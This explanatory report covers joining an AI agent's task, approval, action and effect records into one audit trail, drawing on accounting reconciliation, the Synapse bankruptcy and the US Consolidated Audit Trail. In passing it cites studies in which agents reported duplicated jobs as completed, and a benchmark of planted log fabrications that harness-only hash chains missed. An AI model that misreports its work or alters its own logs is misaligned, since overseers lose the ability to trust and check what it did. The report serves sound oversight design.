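# Joining an AI agent's task, approval and action records into one audit trail

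## The records an agent leaves and what it means to join them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a job and other software carries it out. An agent that renews a company's web addresses might look up the expiry dates in a database, compare prices and pay with a company card. An audit trail is a set of records that lets someone who was not there work out what happened and whether the rules allowed it. The records of an agent's work tend to be spread across several systems, often at several companies, so an auditor has to join them before checking anything.

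The agent interacts with outside systems through tool calls. The model writes the name of a tool and a set of arguments (say, `create_order` with an item, a quantity and a price), and the software around the model (the harness) sends the request and passes the reply back. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call broadly as any request by a model that causes an outside system to read, write, compute or transmit something, which includes both reading a calendar and wiring money. The paper cites a count of 177,436 tools in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for tool calls, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

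In an approval prompt, the harness shows a person the agent's proposed action and waits for a yes or no. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers tool calls, recommends such prompts and recommends showing the user a call's inputs before sending it. It uses the word "SHOULD", which in standards language is weaker than a requirement, so the application's developer decides whether a prompt appears, what it contains and whether a copy is saved.

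### Five records

A job that goes through an approval can leave five records.

- The *task record* is the stored statement of what a person or organization asked the agent to do, with its limits. The requester's organization usually holds it, in a chat history or a ticket.
- The *disclosure record* is the stored copy of what the approver saw before deciding. It belongs with the application that drew the screen, and it is easy to lose, because a screen leaves nothing behind unless somebody arranges to save it.
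- The *approval record* states who said yes or no, to exactly what, when, and under which rules. The approval application holds it, or else an authorization server, the system that issues permissions.
- The *action record* is the log of a tool call, with its arguments and the reply. The harness writes it.
- The *effect record* is the evidence in the system that changed: an order, a payment, a deleted row. Whoever runs that system holds it, and that is often another company.

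Most organizations already have some of these records. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that ordinary logs typically capture only execution events such as "payment executed", with no clear link to what the user wanted or who approved it.

A *join* links two records that concern the same piece of work. A *join key* is a value in both records that links them, such as an order number, a case number, or the trace identifier that monitoring software gives to every operation resulting from one request. An *orphan* is a record that should have a counterpart but doesn't. *Reconciliation* means comparing records that different parties kept independently, listing the differences and explaining each one, as accountants do when they match an invoice to an order and a delivery.

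*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. Every tool call left a log entry that was good enough for debugging but lacked the case number under which the lender filed its decisions. Without that shared key, auditors who started from a rejected applicant could not reliably find the document checks and policy lookups behind the rejection. After the team made the case number a mandatory header on every call, internal auditors could rebuild the whole chain from that number alone. This required changing the interface of every tool.

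Some keys are fragile because they depend on the model copying a string correctly. The Model Context Protocol, for example, has no session that ties one call to the next. Its guidance is for the server to return a handle, such as a basket number, which the model then includes in its later calls.

### Genuine, complete, in agreement

Vendors often offer a signed log as an audit trail, but a signature only helps an auditor establish whether the records are genuine. The auditor also needs to know whether the set of records is complete and whether the records agree with one another.

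A record is genuine if its stated writer wrote it and nobody has altered it since. Cryptography is good at checking this. A *hash* is a short value computed from a document, and it almost certainly changes if the document does. If every log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, an outside party who holds a copy of a later hash can detect an edit to an old entry. A signature links an entry to the holder of a secret key. But as Surapani and colleagues point out, a signed approval proves only that somebody used the key, not that a human intended the particular action that followed.

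Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's log lists three emails, is hash-chained and signed, and verifies. The firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, lists four from the agent's account. Zhao proves that no signature could have revealed an unlogged action. An action that the agent's side never logged changes none of the signed entries, so they verify whether or not it took place. Only a record written by another party or system can distinguish the two cases. Even then, the gateway's list can't show whether the agent or a person using the same account sent the fourth email.

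Agent records seldom have a writer other than the harness. *Hearsay* (2026), a benchmark built around the records that harnesses write, reports an audit of sixteen agent frameworks, and the harness was the only writer in all of them. AI models and a human panel who examined such records could identify what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten, but even the best of them noticed only half of the alterations that the researchers had made to a record. Zhao reports that in another of the benchmark's tests, a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

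Records agree when their contents match. For one email in Zhao's case, the authorization server recorded a person approving a permission for a specific recipient and attachment hash. Three seconds later the agent logged a call with the same recipient and hash, and one second after that the gateway recorded delivering a matching file. The comparison has to run in both directions, because checking the agent's log against the gateway's finds entries for emails that were never sent, while checking the gateway's log against the agent's finds sent emails that the agent didn't log.

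### Twenty monitors, ordered twice

In an invented example, an employee asks a purchasing agent for 20 monitors for at most $5,000. The agent finds a model at $240 and shows the employee's manager an approval card for 20 monitors at $240 each, $4,800 in total. The manager approves. The agent sends the order, but the supplier's interface times out. The agent sends it again, receives an order number and reports that the job is done. But the first request had also reached the supplier, which books two orders totaling $9,600.

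| Record | Holder | Contents | Verdict on this record alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Employer's request system | 20 monitors, at most $5,000 | Clear request with a limit |
| Disclosure | Agent application | Card: 20 at $240, total $4,800 | The sum is right |
| Approval | Employer's approval system | Manager approved the card at 10:02 | The right person said yes |
| Action | Agent's harness | 10:03, order sent, no reply in time; 10:04, order sent again, S-1042 confirmed at $4,800 | A failed call, then a successful retry |
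| Effect | Supplier's order system | S-1041 and S-1042, each for 20 monitors at $4,800 | Two ordinary orders from a known customer |

No row contains an error. Neither order exceeds the $5,000 limit, the supplier has no copy of that limit, and the approval system has no copy of the orders. The fault appears when someone compares the approval with the supplier's order book and finds one approval for $4,800 and two orders totaling $9,600. One of the orders is an orphan, meaning it has no approval of its own. All five records are genuine and every call and order is in somebody's log, so the records would pass tests of both authenticity and completeness.

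That comparison requires a way to link the orders to the approval. If the agent had included the approval number as a customer reference, both orders would carry it, and a search for that number would return two orders where there should be one. Without the reference, the auditor has to match on product, quantity, price and time, and can't tell a duplicate from a second purchase that somebody wanted.

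More care by the agent can prevent only some duplicate actions, because a timeout looks the same whether the request never arrived, succeeded but its reply was lost, or is still in progress. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine models through 25,930 trials in a sandbox of six simulated services and compared the results with a ledger of what had taken effect. Leading models instructed to act exactly once usually checked before retrying, and they duplicated an action in only 0.5% of the trials in which the reply was lost. When the first request was still in progress, the check found nothing and the same models produced duplicates in 56% of trials. When the network delivered a single request twice, the duplicate rate was 74%. In that case, the agent's log would contain one call and one success, with no sign of the duplicate. The agents' own reports were also little help, since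 the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the trials with a duplicate.

An *idempotency key*, an identifier sent with a request so that repeating the request has no further effect, would have prevented the second order. In the draft Internet standard *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), the client generates a unique key for each request and sends the same key if it retries. If the server has already finished the work, it should return the first result without repeating the work. If the work is still in progress, it should return a conflict error, and if the key arrives with different request contents, it should refuse the request. In the example, the agent's second call would have returned order S-1041, or an error until that order was ready, and the supplier would have shipped 20 monitors.

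Li found that offering a key on every action cut duplicates from 28% of trials to 4%. All the remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key on the retry. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) confirm that agents do not always reuse a valid key. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the researchers called a spare key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when they called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two sister models reused the valid key every time.

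It seems safer to let ordinary software make the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key made by hashing the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time window. With this method, two identical purchase orders would share a key if they fell in the same window, even if the company wanted both. Deriving the key from the approval's number avoids this, because retries under one approval share a key and a second approval produces a new one. If the supplier stores the key with the order, it also serves as a join key.

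All of this depends on the supplier's interface accepting keys, and most interfaces probably do not. API Evangelist's *Idempotency-Key*, a page in a catalogue of programming interfaces, counts roughly 127 providers that declare the header under its usual name, mostly for payments, compared with tens of thousands of interfaces that accept this kind of request.

### How gaps compound

Five records in a row need four joins: task to disclosure, disclosure to approval, approval to action, action to effect. Suppose each join succeeds in 98% of runs and the failures are independent. The share of runs that an auditor can follow from end to end is then

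0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.922,

or about 92%. Out of 1,000 runs, 78 have a break somewhere. To get 99% of runs through, each join would have to succeed about 99.75% of the time.

The four joins probably don't fail independently. If each still succeeds 98% of the time, the share of runs that join end to end could be anywhere from 92%, if no run has more than one break, to 98%, if all four joins always fail together. Clustering therefore raises the overall figure, but the breaks probably cluster in the runs where something went wrong. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) notes that error paths, retries, approvals and handoffs between agents are often missing from current logs or only weakly represented in them. In the monitor example, the timeout led to the duplicate and also left the agent without the order number of S-1041, which an auditor would want for the join. An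 auditor who samples only the runs that join cleanly would then find too few duplicates.

A shared cause can also break the same join in every run, as the missing case number did at the lender. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant log entry contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds.

### Four questions for every case

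Any scheme for linking an agent's records has to answer the same four questions.

1. What is the key? In the monitor example it could be an approval number, an idempotency key, or nothing better than a matching price and date.
2. Who issues it? If the agent's harness makes up the number, the harness can also leave it off. Where several agents or companies share a job, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the duty of keeping the trail coherent to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that hands out the work.
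3. Who holds the other copy? The employer could not have found the duplicate from its own files. It needed the supplier's order book, and a supplier may be slow to share it, or may have deleted it.
4. Does a mismatch stop the action or only show up later? With an idempotency key the supplier declines to book the second order at 10:04. With only a shared approval number, somebody finds the duplicate at the end of the month, by which time 40 monitors may be standing in the hallway.

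## How accounting matches orders, deliveries and invoices

Companies had to join records from different parties long before they had AI agents. To decide whether to pay a supplier, they usually use a *three-way match*, which compares the purchase order (what the company agreed to buy, and at what price), the goods receipt (what the warehouse counted on arrival) and the supplier's invoice. The join key is the order number, which the buyer issues and the supplier repeats on the invoice.

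Suppose order 4417 is for 50 chairs at $80 each. The warehouse counts 48 chairs, and the supplier bills for 50 at $82. The accounting software uses the order number to find the order and the receipt, then compares the billed quantity with the quantities ordered and received, and the billed price with the agreed price. The billed price is 2.5% too high, which may be within the company's tolerance (the difference it has decided to ignore). But the supplier has billed for two chairs that never arrived, so the invoice becomes an exception.

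Oracle's *Understanding the Matching Process* explains that the software then makes a matching invoice available for payment. If an invoice fails to match, the software flags it and logs every rule that it broke. A person still has to explain the difference. According to Sage Intacct's *Match tolerances overview*, the purchasing manager either corrects the lines in question or accepts the exception and overrides it. For the chairs, the manager might learn that the last two are on a later truck, or ask the supplier for a new invoice.

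The tolerance determines how large a billing error the company will pay without review. In Microsoft's *Examples* of matching policies, a company's controller sets it at 10% of the price total. On its own, that rule would let a supplier bill $4,400 for a $4,000 order. With no tolerance, every rounding difference would add to the exceptions that people have to review. O'Reilly's *3–9. Automate Three-Way Matching*, from an older accounting handbook, calls the number of exceptions "startling" where clerks match by hand.

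Some organizations don't require a record of delivery for small purchases. Under Clemson University's *Procurement Policies and Procedures*, if an invoice of $2,500 or less agrees with its order, the university notifies the buyer and pays unless the buyer objects within five days. The university reasons that the risk is low compared with the effort of documenting delivery. But if the buyer doesn't object, the record doesn't show whether they checked the delivery or never opened the message. An approval prompt that let an agent proceed after a period of silence would have the same problem.

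A match should also use up the part of the order it covers. Once the company has paid for 48 of the chairs, only two remain open on order 4417, so a second copy of the invoice fails to match. The same rule would expose the duplicate monitor order, because the first order would already have used up the only approval.

### Bank reconciliation

A three-way match tests one purchase. A bank reconciliation tests a whole account over a period, usually a month, by comparing the company's own cash ledger with the bank's statement. The two closing balances rarely agree, and the accountant's job is to account for every dollar of the difference. In an invented example:

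| Item | Company's ledger | Bank's statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closing balance | $12,000 | $13,150 |
| Check sent to a supplier, not yet cashed | | −$1,500 |
| Deposit made on the last evening | | +$400 |
| Bank fee that nobody entered | −$40 | |
| Payment of $450 entered as $540 | +$90 | |
| Adjusted balance | $12,050 | $12,050 |

The check and the deposit are timing differences. Neither party has made a mistake, and both items should appear on a later statement. The fee and the swapped digits are errors that somebody has to correct in the ledger.

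On the closing date, a timing difference looks the same as a missing transaction, so the accountant waits and investigates any item that still hasn't cleared after the normal delay. Agent records need the same allowance for delays. If a supplier books its orders overnight, a comparison at midnight will list the whole evening's purchases as unmatched. Comparing only totals is also risky, because a missing $300 payment and a spurious $300 payment cancel out.

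### Different interests, separate duties

The three-way match works because the people who write the documents have different interests. The supplier gains from a high invoice and the buyer from a low one, while the warehouse clerk who counts the delivery gains from neither. Companies strengthen the check through *separation of duties*, giving different people the authority to order, receive and pay, so that a false payment requires at least two of them to cooperate.

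Separation doesn't help if those people collude, and it helps less if one record is copied from another. If a clerk copies the quantity from the order instead of counting the boxes, the third document adds no independent evidence of what arrived. An agent's action log has the same weakness, because usually only the harness writes to it. Having a second agent read that log and sign off on the delivery doesn't add a check of what arrived.

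### The two directions of an audit

Auditors test records in two directions. *Auditing Standard No. 15*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing rules for US public companies, lists the claims that a company's management makes through its accounts. One is that "recorded transactions have occurred during a given period". Auditors test this claim by vouching, which means picking entries from the ledger and looking for outside evidence of each, such as a delivery note or a customer's confirmation.

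Another claim is completeness, meaning that the ledger contains everything it should. An auditor can't test this by sampling the ledger, because an unrecorded transaction isn't there to sample, as the audit software company Fieldguide points out. The auditor has to start from evidence outside the ledger, such as a supplier's statement, and look for the matching entry. Auditors call this tracing, which is unrelated to the traces that monitoring software records.

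In an audit of an agent, the file of approvals can take the place of the ledger. An auditor who starts from each approval and looks for its effect will find approved actions that the agent never carried out. To find unapproved actions, the auditor has to start from the effects, such as the orders in the supplier's system, and look for an approval for each one.

Starting from the agent's action log instead would miss whatever the harness didn't log. The list of effects also has to cover every system the agent can reach, just as an audit of cash has to cover every bank account.

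Sampling is a poor way to find rare unapproved actions. If 5 of 10,000 changes lack an approval, a random sample of 60 has about a 3% chance of including one. If the records share a key, software can check all 10,000.

### Matching without a shared key

Without a shared key, an auditor has to match records by their contents, such as amounts and times. *Exact matching* requires the chosen fields to be identical, so it misses a payment of $100.00 that the bank recorded as $99.70 after a fee. *Tolerance matching* accepts small differences, such as amounts within 1% or times within five minutes, so it also accepts more coincidental matches. *Probabilistic matching* estimates how strongly each agreement between two records suggests that they belong together. The standard method comes from a 1969 paper by the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, and statistical agencies use it to link files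 about the same people.

The method needs two probabilities for each field. *m* is the probability that the field agrees when two records belong to the same transaction. *u* is the probability that it agrees when they belong to different ones. The weights are:

- if the field agrees, log2(m/u);
- if it disagrees, log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)).

A pair's score is the sum of its field weights, and each extra point doubles the odds that the pair is a true match. Agreement on a rare value is strong evidence because u, the probability that two unrelated records agree on it, is small.

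Suppose a company has 1,000 approvals and 1,000 payments from one working day, with no shared number. It has about 100 equally active users. The probabilities below are invented but plausible:

| Field that agrees | m | u | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | 0.98 | 0.01 | 6.6 |
| Amount | 0.95 | 0.02 | 5.6 |
| Time, within five minutes | 0.90 | 0.02 | 5.5 |

A pair that agrees on all three scores 17.7, which multiplies the odds by about 210,000. There are a million possible pairs and at most 1,000 true ones, so the odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to about 210 to 1 in favor, a probability of 99.5%. If the user and the time agree but the amount doesn't, the amount contributes −4.3, the total falls to 7.8 and the probability falls to about 18%. Fellegi and Sunter handled such cases with two thresholds: the program links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and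 leaves the rest to a person.

This fails when many agents act at once. Suppose that all the company's agents use one service account, start work at nine o'clock and mostly buy the same $20 subscription. The user field agrees for every pair, so its weight is zero. If half of the unrelated pairs fall within five minutes of each other and 30% have the same amount, the weights for time and amount drop to 0.8 and 1.7. A pair that agrees on all three fields then has about a 0.6% chance of being a true match. That figure is probably still too high, because adding the weights assumes that the fields agree independently, and agents on the same schedule tend to share both the time and the amount.

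Matching each approval to only one payment doesn't always reveal which payment is unapproved. With 50 approvals and 51 identical payments, the auditor knows that one payment is unapproved but can't tell which. If one approved payment fails and an unapproved one for the same amount goes through, there are 50 approvals and 50 payments, so the lists match perfectly. A missed match takes somebody an hour to investigate, but a false match uses up an approval and hides the unapproved payment, so it makes sense to set a high upper threshold for accepting a match.

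### Synapse: the ledger and the money

Synapse Financial Technologies connected about 100 financial apps to four banks. The banks held most of the customers' money in pooled accounts and said they did not know whose money was in which pool. Synapse's ledger was supposed to show each customer's share. Synapse filed for bankruptcy on April 22, 2024, and in May customers lost access to their money.

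The court case produced an unusually detailed account of a failed reconciliation. Jelena McWilliams, the trustee in charge of the bankrupt company, reported in *Amended Chapter 11 Trustee's Initial Status Report* (2024) that the banks held about $180 million in early June, while the ledgers showed about $265 million still owed to customers, a gap of $85 million. Two weeks later, her *Chapter 11 Trustee's Third Status Report* (2024) put the shortfall at $65 million to $96 million. The range was wide because some banks also held about $31 million from interest and rebates, and nobody had worked out how much of it belonged to customers.

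Synapse's ledger and the banks' records differed on how much money each bank held and for whom. One of the four banks, Lineage, had checked its cash against the records of the Federal Reserve, which processes payments between banks, and the two matched. Synapse's final ledger showed a materially different balance for Lineage, according to the bank's statement in *Chapter 11 Trustee's Sixth Status Report* (McWilliams, 2024).

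Another bank, Evolve, gave a more striking example in an exhibit to the trustee's third report. On April 11, Synapse's ledger showed $109 million belonging to customers of Yotta, a savings app, at two of the other banks and a network of six more. On May 17, it showed $1.4 million. Evolve stated that none of these institutions had paid the customers and that it had received no money from them between those dates. Evolve had a reason to blame the ledger, because it and Synapse were publicly accusing each other over missing money. But Lineage's comparison with Federal Reserve records, which neither Lineage nor Synapse wrote, also counts against the ledger.

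Several things made the gap hard to resolve:

- Synapse often routed a customer's deposits to one bank and the withdrawals through another, so no bank could work out a balance from its own files.
- Synapse and its brokerage subsidiary shared a single, intertwined ledger, and Evolve found it hard to interpret without people who knew the system.
- Those people had gone. Synapse dismissed all its staff on May 24, the day the trustee took over, and had no money to rehire any of them or to pay forensic accountants.
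- The trustee had heard that two former engineers held the master credentials for Synapse's cloud account. Both said that they had no access.

The banks had to rebuild the balances themselves. The *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, describes how Evolve and Lineage worked from their own transactions, Federal Reserve records and data the trustee had recovered. Lineage hired a former Synapse engineer and generated 16.7 million customer statements for May alone. Evolve said in an update that it still could not locate all the money because the other banks had not handed over the transaction data it needed.

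By April 2025 the banks had paid out most of the $219 million frozen in May 2024, as McWilliams reported in *Chapter 11 Trustee's Sixteenth Status Report* (2025), but many customers had still received less than the ledger showed. The trustee's team ran out of money for its reconciliation before establishing the exact size or source of the shortfall, which appeared to predate the bankruptcy. Nobody would take over the rest of Synapse's data and pay to preserve it. In November 2025 the regulator allocated $46.2 million to the victims from a fund of penalties, according to the CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund*.

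The CFPB's complaint alleges that Synapse and Evolve both knew by September 2023 that Evolve's accounts were short by tens of millions of dollars. Someone had apparently compared the records, but Evolve kept processing transactions with the difference unexplained until May 11, 2024, when it lost access to Synapse's dashboard.

A company whose agents all act through one service account has a similar arrangement. The supplier or bank has accurate totals, but only the agent platform's database links each action to a user and an approval. If that database is lost, nobody can tell from the totals who asked for what. Sending the approval number with every action gives the supplier or bank a second copy of the link. Regular exports of the database would also help, as long as someone outside the platform can read them.

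### Where agents differ from purchasing

Accounting's methods carry over best to agent actions that resemble a purchase from an outside party that keeps its own books. Even then, the starting document may be much less precise than a purchase order, which has fields for the item, quantity and price. A request such as "get the new hires decent monitors, nothing too expensive" has no number to compare. A person or a model has to translate it into fields. A three-way match can then show that the supplier delivered what the fields specify, but not that the fields reflect what the employee meant. A signed purchase mandate fixes the terms before the agent pays, at a point where the user can check the translation.

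Many of an agent's actions also give no counterparty a reason to complain. A supplier sends an invoice because it wants to be paid, but no outside party sends a record when an agent deletes a customer's file or changes who can read a folder, so the organization has to collect the effect record itself. Accounting tolerances are hard to apply to agents too. A price can be 2.5% too high, but there is no obvious way to express as a percentage how far an agent's rewrite of a contract clause departs from the approved wording. For text like that, an exact match is probably the only safe rule.

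Accounting also has more time to check. A company can hold an invoice for days while somebody asks the warehouse about two missing chairs. An agent's email goes out within a second and can't be recalled, so an organization that wants to stop a bad one has to compare it with the approval before the agent sends it.

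## The US Consolidated Audit Trail: joining stock orders across firms

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a database that lets US regulators follow an order for shares or listed options from the customer's broker to the final trade. It joins records across many organizations, as an agent's audit trail often must. Unlike a three-way match, which involves two companies that deal with each other directly, a stock order can pass through several firms, each with its own books, and none of them sees the whole chain.

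The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, ordered the system in 2012. The stock and options exchanges own it jointly with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises brokers, through a company called CAT LLC. A FINRA subsidiary runs the system.

### What came before

For decades, regulators who wanted details of trades sent brokers a paper questionnaire, known as a blue sheet after its color. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), an electronic version replaced it in the late 1980s and is still in use. Blue sheets cover only executed trades, so they omit the canceled orders used in spoofing, a form of manipulation in which a trader places orders to create a false impression of demand and then cancels them.

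A 1996 settlement with the SEC required FINRA's predecessor to build the Order Audit Trail System (OATS) for shares listed on Nasdaq. A settlement in 2000 required a group of exchanges to build a similar system for options. Neither system followed an order across the whole market. To combine such sources, regulators had to convert them to one format and then find fields they shared. Some sources had no key fields in common, and others had fields too coarse to identify a single order, so staff had to link the records by hand.

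On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour, in what became known as the flash crash. In a letter to the SEC, CAT LLC (2026) recalls that the SEC could not fully analyze that day with the existing audit trails. In July 2012, the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required a single audit trail. It approved a plan in 2016, brokers began reporting in stages in 2020, and the system's owners declared it complete in July 2024.

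### Six reports of one order

Suppose a customer asks Broker A to buy 500 shares. Broker A passes the order to Broker B, which sends it to an exchange, where it trades. The three firms file six reports (the identifiers are invented):

| Report | Filed by | Link to the previous step | Link to the next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New order | Broker A | Code for the customer's account | Order ID A-17 |
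| Order sent to Broker B | Broker A | Order ID A-17 | Routed order ID R-88 |
| Order received | Broker B | Routed order ID R-88 | Order ID B-05 |
| Order sent to the exchange | Broker B | Order ID B-05 | Routed order ID R-41 |
| Order received | Exchange | Routed order ID R-41 | Order ID X-09 |
| Trade | Exchange | Order ID X-09 | Seller's order ID |

Each report after the first shares an identifier with the one before it, but no identifier appears in all six. The system's plan calls this a "daisy chain". The database's software follows the chain and then gives all six reports the same number, the CAT-Order-ID, which a regulator can use to retrieve the whole history. Each firm can therefore keep its own numbering, as long as it also stores the identifier that came with the order.

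Joins inside a firm are easier to repair than joins between firms. Broker A writes both of the reports that contain A-17, so if they disagree, it can find the mistake in its own files. R-88 links the two firms' reports only if Broker A sends it with the order, Broker B stores it unchanged and both firms report it. The software also compares the date, the stock's symbol and the codes of the two firms. If Broker B's system drops the hyphen from R-88, each report looks fine on its own, but the software can't match them.

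The supplier in the monitor example was in Broker B's position, but it stored no identifier from the employer that could link the two companies' records as R-88 did for the brokers.

The error rate was as high as 40% when the system began testing joins between firms on live data on August 10, 2020. It fell to 20% by the end of the month and 11% by October 2, according to figures from the software vendor Gresham Technologies in A-Team Insight's *The Next CAT Deadline is Here*. Mismatched routed order IDs accounted for 56% of the remaining errors. Only 0.67% of submissions were late, so firms had learned to report on time well before they could match their reports to other firms'. At an 11% error rate, an order that passed between brokers twice would have joined end to end only 79% of the time, assuming independent failures.

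Gresham owned a company that helped brokers with these errors, so it had a reason to stress them. Brokers also had a reason to fix them, because FINRA had suggested that firms with a sustained error rate below 5%, and below 2% after corrections, could stop reporting the same orders to OATS. FINRA retired OATS in September 2021, after deciding that the new system met its standards for accuracy and reliability, so the error rate had presumably fallen further by then.

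### Clocks

Regulators also need to know the order of events, which is difficult when every firm uses its own clock. FINRA's *Consolidated Audit Trail*, part of a 2026 report on its oversight of brokers, gives 50 milliseconds as the acceptable drift. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) describes a new clock rule that the SEC proposed in November 2026. Most clocks would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, while clocks that record only manual orders and allocation reports would have to stay within one second. Firms would check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the logs for at least three years.

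Two clocks that both meet the 50-millisecond limit can differ by 100 milliseconds. If Broker A's clock is 50 milliseconds fast and Broker B's is 50 milliseconds slow, an order that takes 10 milliseconds to travel will appear to arrive 90 milliseconds before it left. The routed order ID shows which event came first, because Broker B can't have received R-88 before Broker A sent it.

The system receives too many events for timestamps to work as a join key. CAT LLC reports an average of 788 billion events a day in the first quarter of 2026. If they all fell within normal trading hours, that would be about 34 million a second, or more than three million in 100 milliseconds.

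An auditor checking whether an approval came before an agent's action has a similar problem if the two records come from different companies. The auditor can establish the order without timestamps if the action record includes an approval number that the approval system creates only after someone has approved the action.

### The correction cycle

Firms must submit their reports for a trading day (T) by 8 a.m. Eastern Time on the next business day. The software checks the reports, tries to link them and sends each firm a list of errors. The firm has until 8 a.m. on the third business day after T (T+3) to submit corrections. In March 2026, the SEC extended the deadline for giving regulators the corrected and linked data from T+5 to T+6.

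FINRA can discipline a broker that doesn't make the corrections. The failures it has found include missing T+3 deadlines and not correcting inaccurate data that had produced no error message. The second is harder to avoid because the broker has to notice the mistake itself. FINRA recommends that brokers compare their submissions with their own order and trade records, and keep a map of which internal field corresponds to which field in the central database.

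CAT LLC considered cutting the time for linking from four days to two, which would have saved $6 million to $8 million a year. Firms would still have had 24 hours to repair a broken link but would not have been told whether the repair had worked. Industry groups objected that the change would raise brokers' compliance costs, and the SEC declined to adopt it.

An organization that joins its agents' records could copy most of this cycle internally by sending every broken join to a named team with a deadline, then rerunning the match. This would be harder with outside suppliers, because the SEC and FINRA can compel a broker to fix its half of a join, but a company that buys monitors from a supplier would probably have to write that duty into the contract.

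The cycle does not stop bad trades. US share trades normally settle on the next business day, so the buyer has usually paid several days before regulators receive the linked record.

### A trade of 100 shares, or 1,000

Two reports can join correctly and still contradict each other. When brokers trade shares with each other away from an exchange, one or both must report the trade to a facility that passes the price on for publication. They also report it to the audit trail. FINRA's *CAT*, a guide to a tool that compares the two sets of reports, gives an example in which a fictional broker buys 100 shares from another. The buyer reports 100 shares to the facility and, the next day, 1,000 shares to the audit trail.

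The tool looks for a "Linkage Key", a combination of values that identifies the trade. Both reports have the same key, so the tool marks them as linked. It then compares their prices and volumes, finds the discrepancy and flags it to ABC Capital about six business days after the trade.

FINRA notes that only one version of such a trade can be accurate and that it can't tell which to rely on. ABC Capital wrote both reports, so neither is independent evidence for the other. DEF Markets' own report of sending the order, which was for 100 shares, should help an investigator decide which version is accurate.

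The tool can report a disagreement about volume only because the volume isn't part of the key. If it were, the two reports would have failed to join, and the tool would have listed them as unlinked. Similarly, if an auditor had to match an agent's orders to approvals by quantity and price, an order for the wrong quantity would look like an unapproved order and an unused approval. With a separate approval number to match on, the auditor can compare the quantities and prices.

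FINRA calculates the mismatch rate as a share of linked trades, so that rate and the rate of broken links only make sense together. A broker with many broken links could have a low mismatch rate because the tool had compared few of its trades.

### Ten times the expected volume

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the system would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was about $248 million. The exchanges and FINRA had also lent $915 million toward building and operating the system, and most of that has not been repaid.

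The main reason for the overrun was volume. The 2016 plan assumed 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. According to the SEC, the actual totals were 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024. Much of the growth came from options, where computers constantly revise the prices at which their owners offer to trade. The median daily number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

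The system cost less per record than expected. The 2016 estimate works out to about $3.80 per million records, while $248 million spread over the 2024 volume is about $1.60 per million events. Cloud computing fees, the largest expense, hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, even though volume grew by 41%.

Agents could produce a similar surprise, because an agent that checks an order's status every few seconds generates thousands of records a day, and somebody has to pay to store and link them. One way to control the cost is to leave some records unlinked. In December 2024 the SEC let the system stop linking the quotes of options market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell. CAT LLC later estimated that this and related changes would save about $30 million in the first year. An agent platform could store every tool call but link only the calls that change something. This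 would make some leaks harder to investigate, because an agent can leak a file just by reading it and passing its contents on.

### What the SEC cut, and what it kept

By June 2026 the year's budget had fallen to about $147 million, from an initial $156 million. Some of the savings since 2024 came from more efficient processing, but others came from reducing what regulators can see or delaying when they can see it.

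The software originally built a first version of each order's history by 9 p.m. on T+1 and a final version by T+5. National Law Review's *Declawing the CAT* (2025) explains that the SEC dropped the daily first version in September 2025, though regulators could still request it. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) made the change permanent. After a sudden market crash, investigators now have to request the first version or wait for the final one.

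A report that arrives after the deadline may belong to a history that the software has already assembled. In September 2025 the SEC ended the routine use of "Full Replay", which rebuilt late records into complete histories, but kept a more limited process that runs every quarter. CAT LLC wanted to eliminate both, which would have saved another $1.5 million to $2 million a year, but the SEC refused in March 2026. CAT LLC argued that late data is a small percentage of the total. This argument is weak if reports tend to be late when something has gone wrong, since investigators may most want to see those orders.

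The original rules required audit trail data to be kept for six years. The SEC reduced this to five years in September 2025 and three in March 2026. The March change, together with shorter limits for some other data, should save $23.5 million to $32 million a year, far more than ending the late-data process would have. Investigators who start work four years after a suspicious trade may find that the linked record no longer exists.

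In the March order, the SEC called the package a reasonable balance between lower costs and the system's core regulatory uses. FINRA (2026) argued in a letter that June that a consolidated trail plays an essential role in oversight and market integrity. CAT LLC cited a 2022 fraud case in which the SEC used the data to uncover a scheme that had made at least $47 million from illegal trades. It also warned that regulators have no realistic substitute now that OATS is gone.

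### Who should hold the joined record

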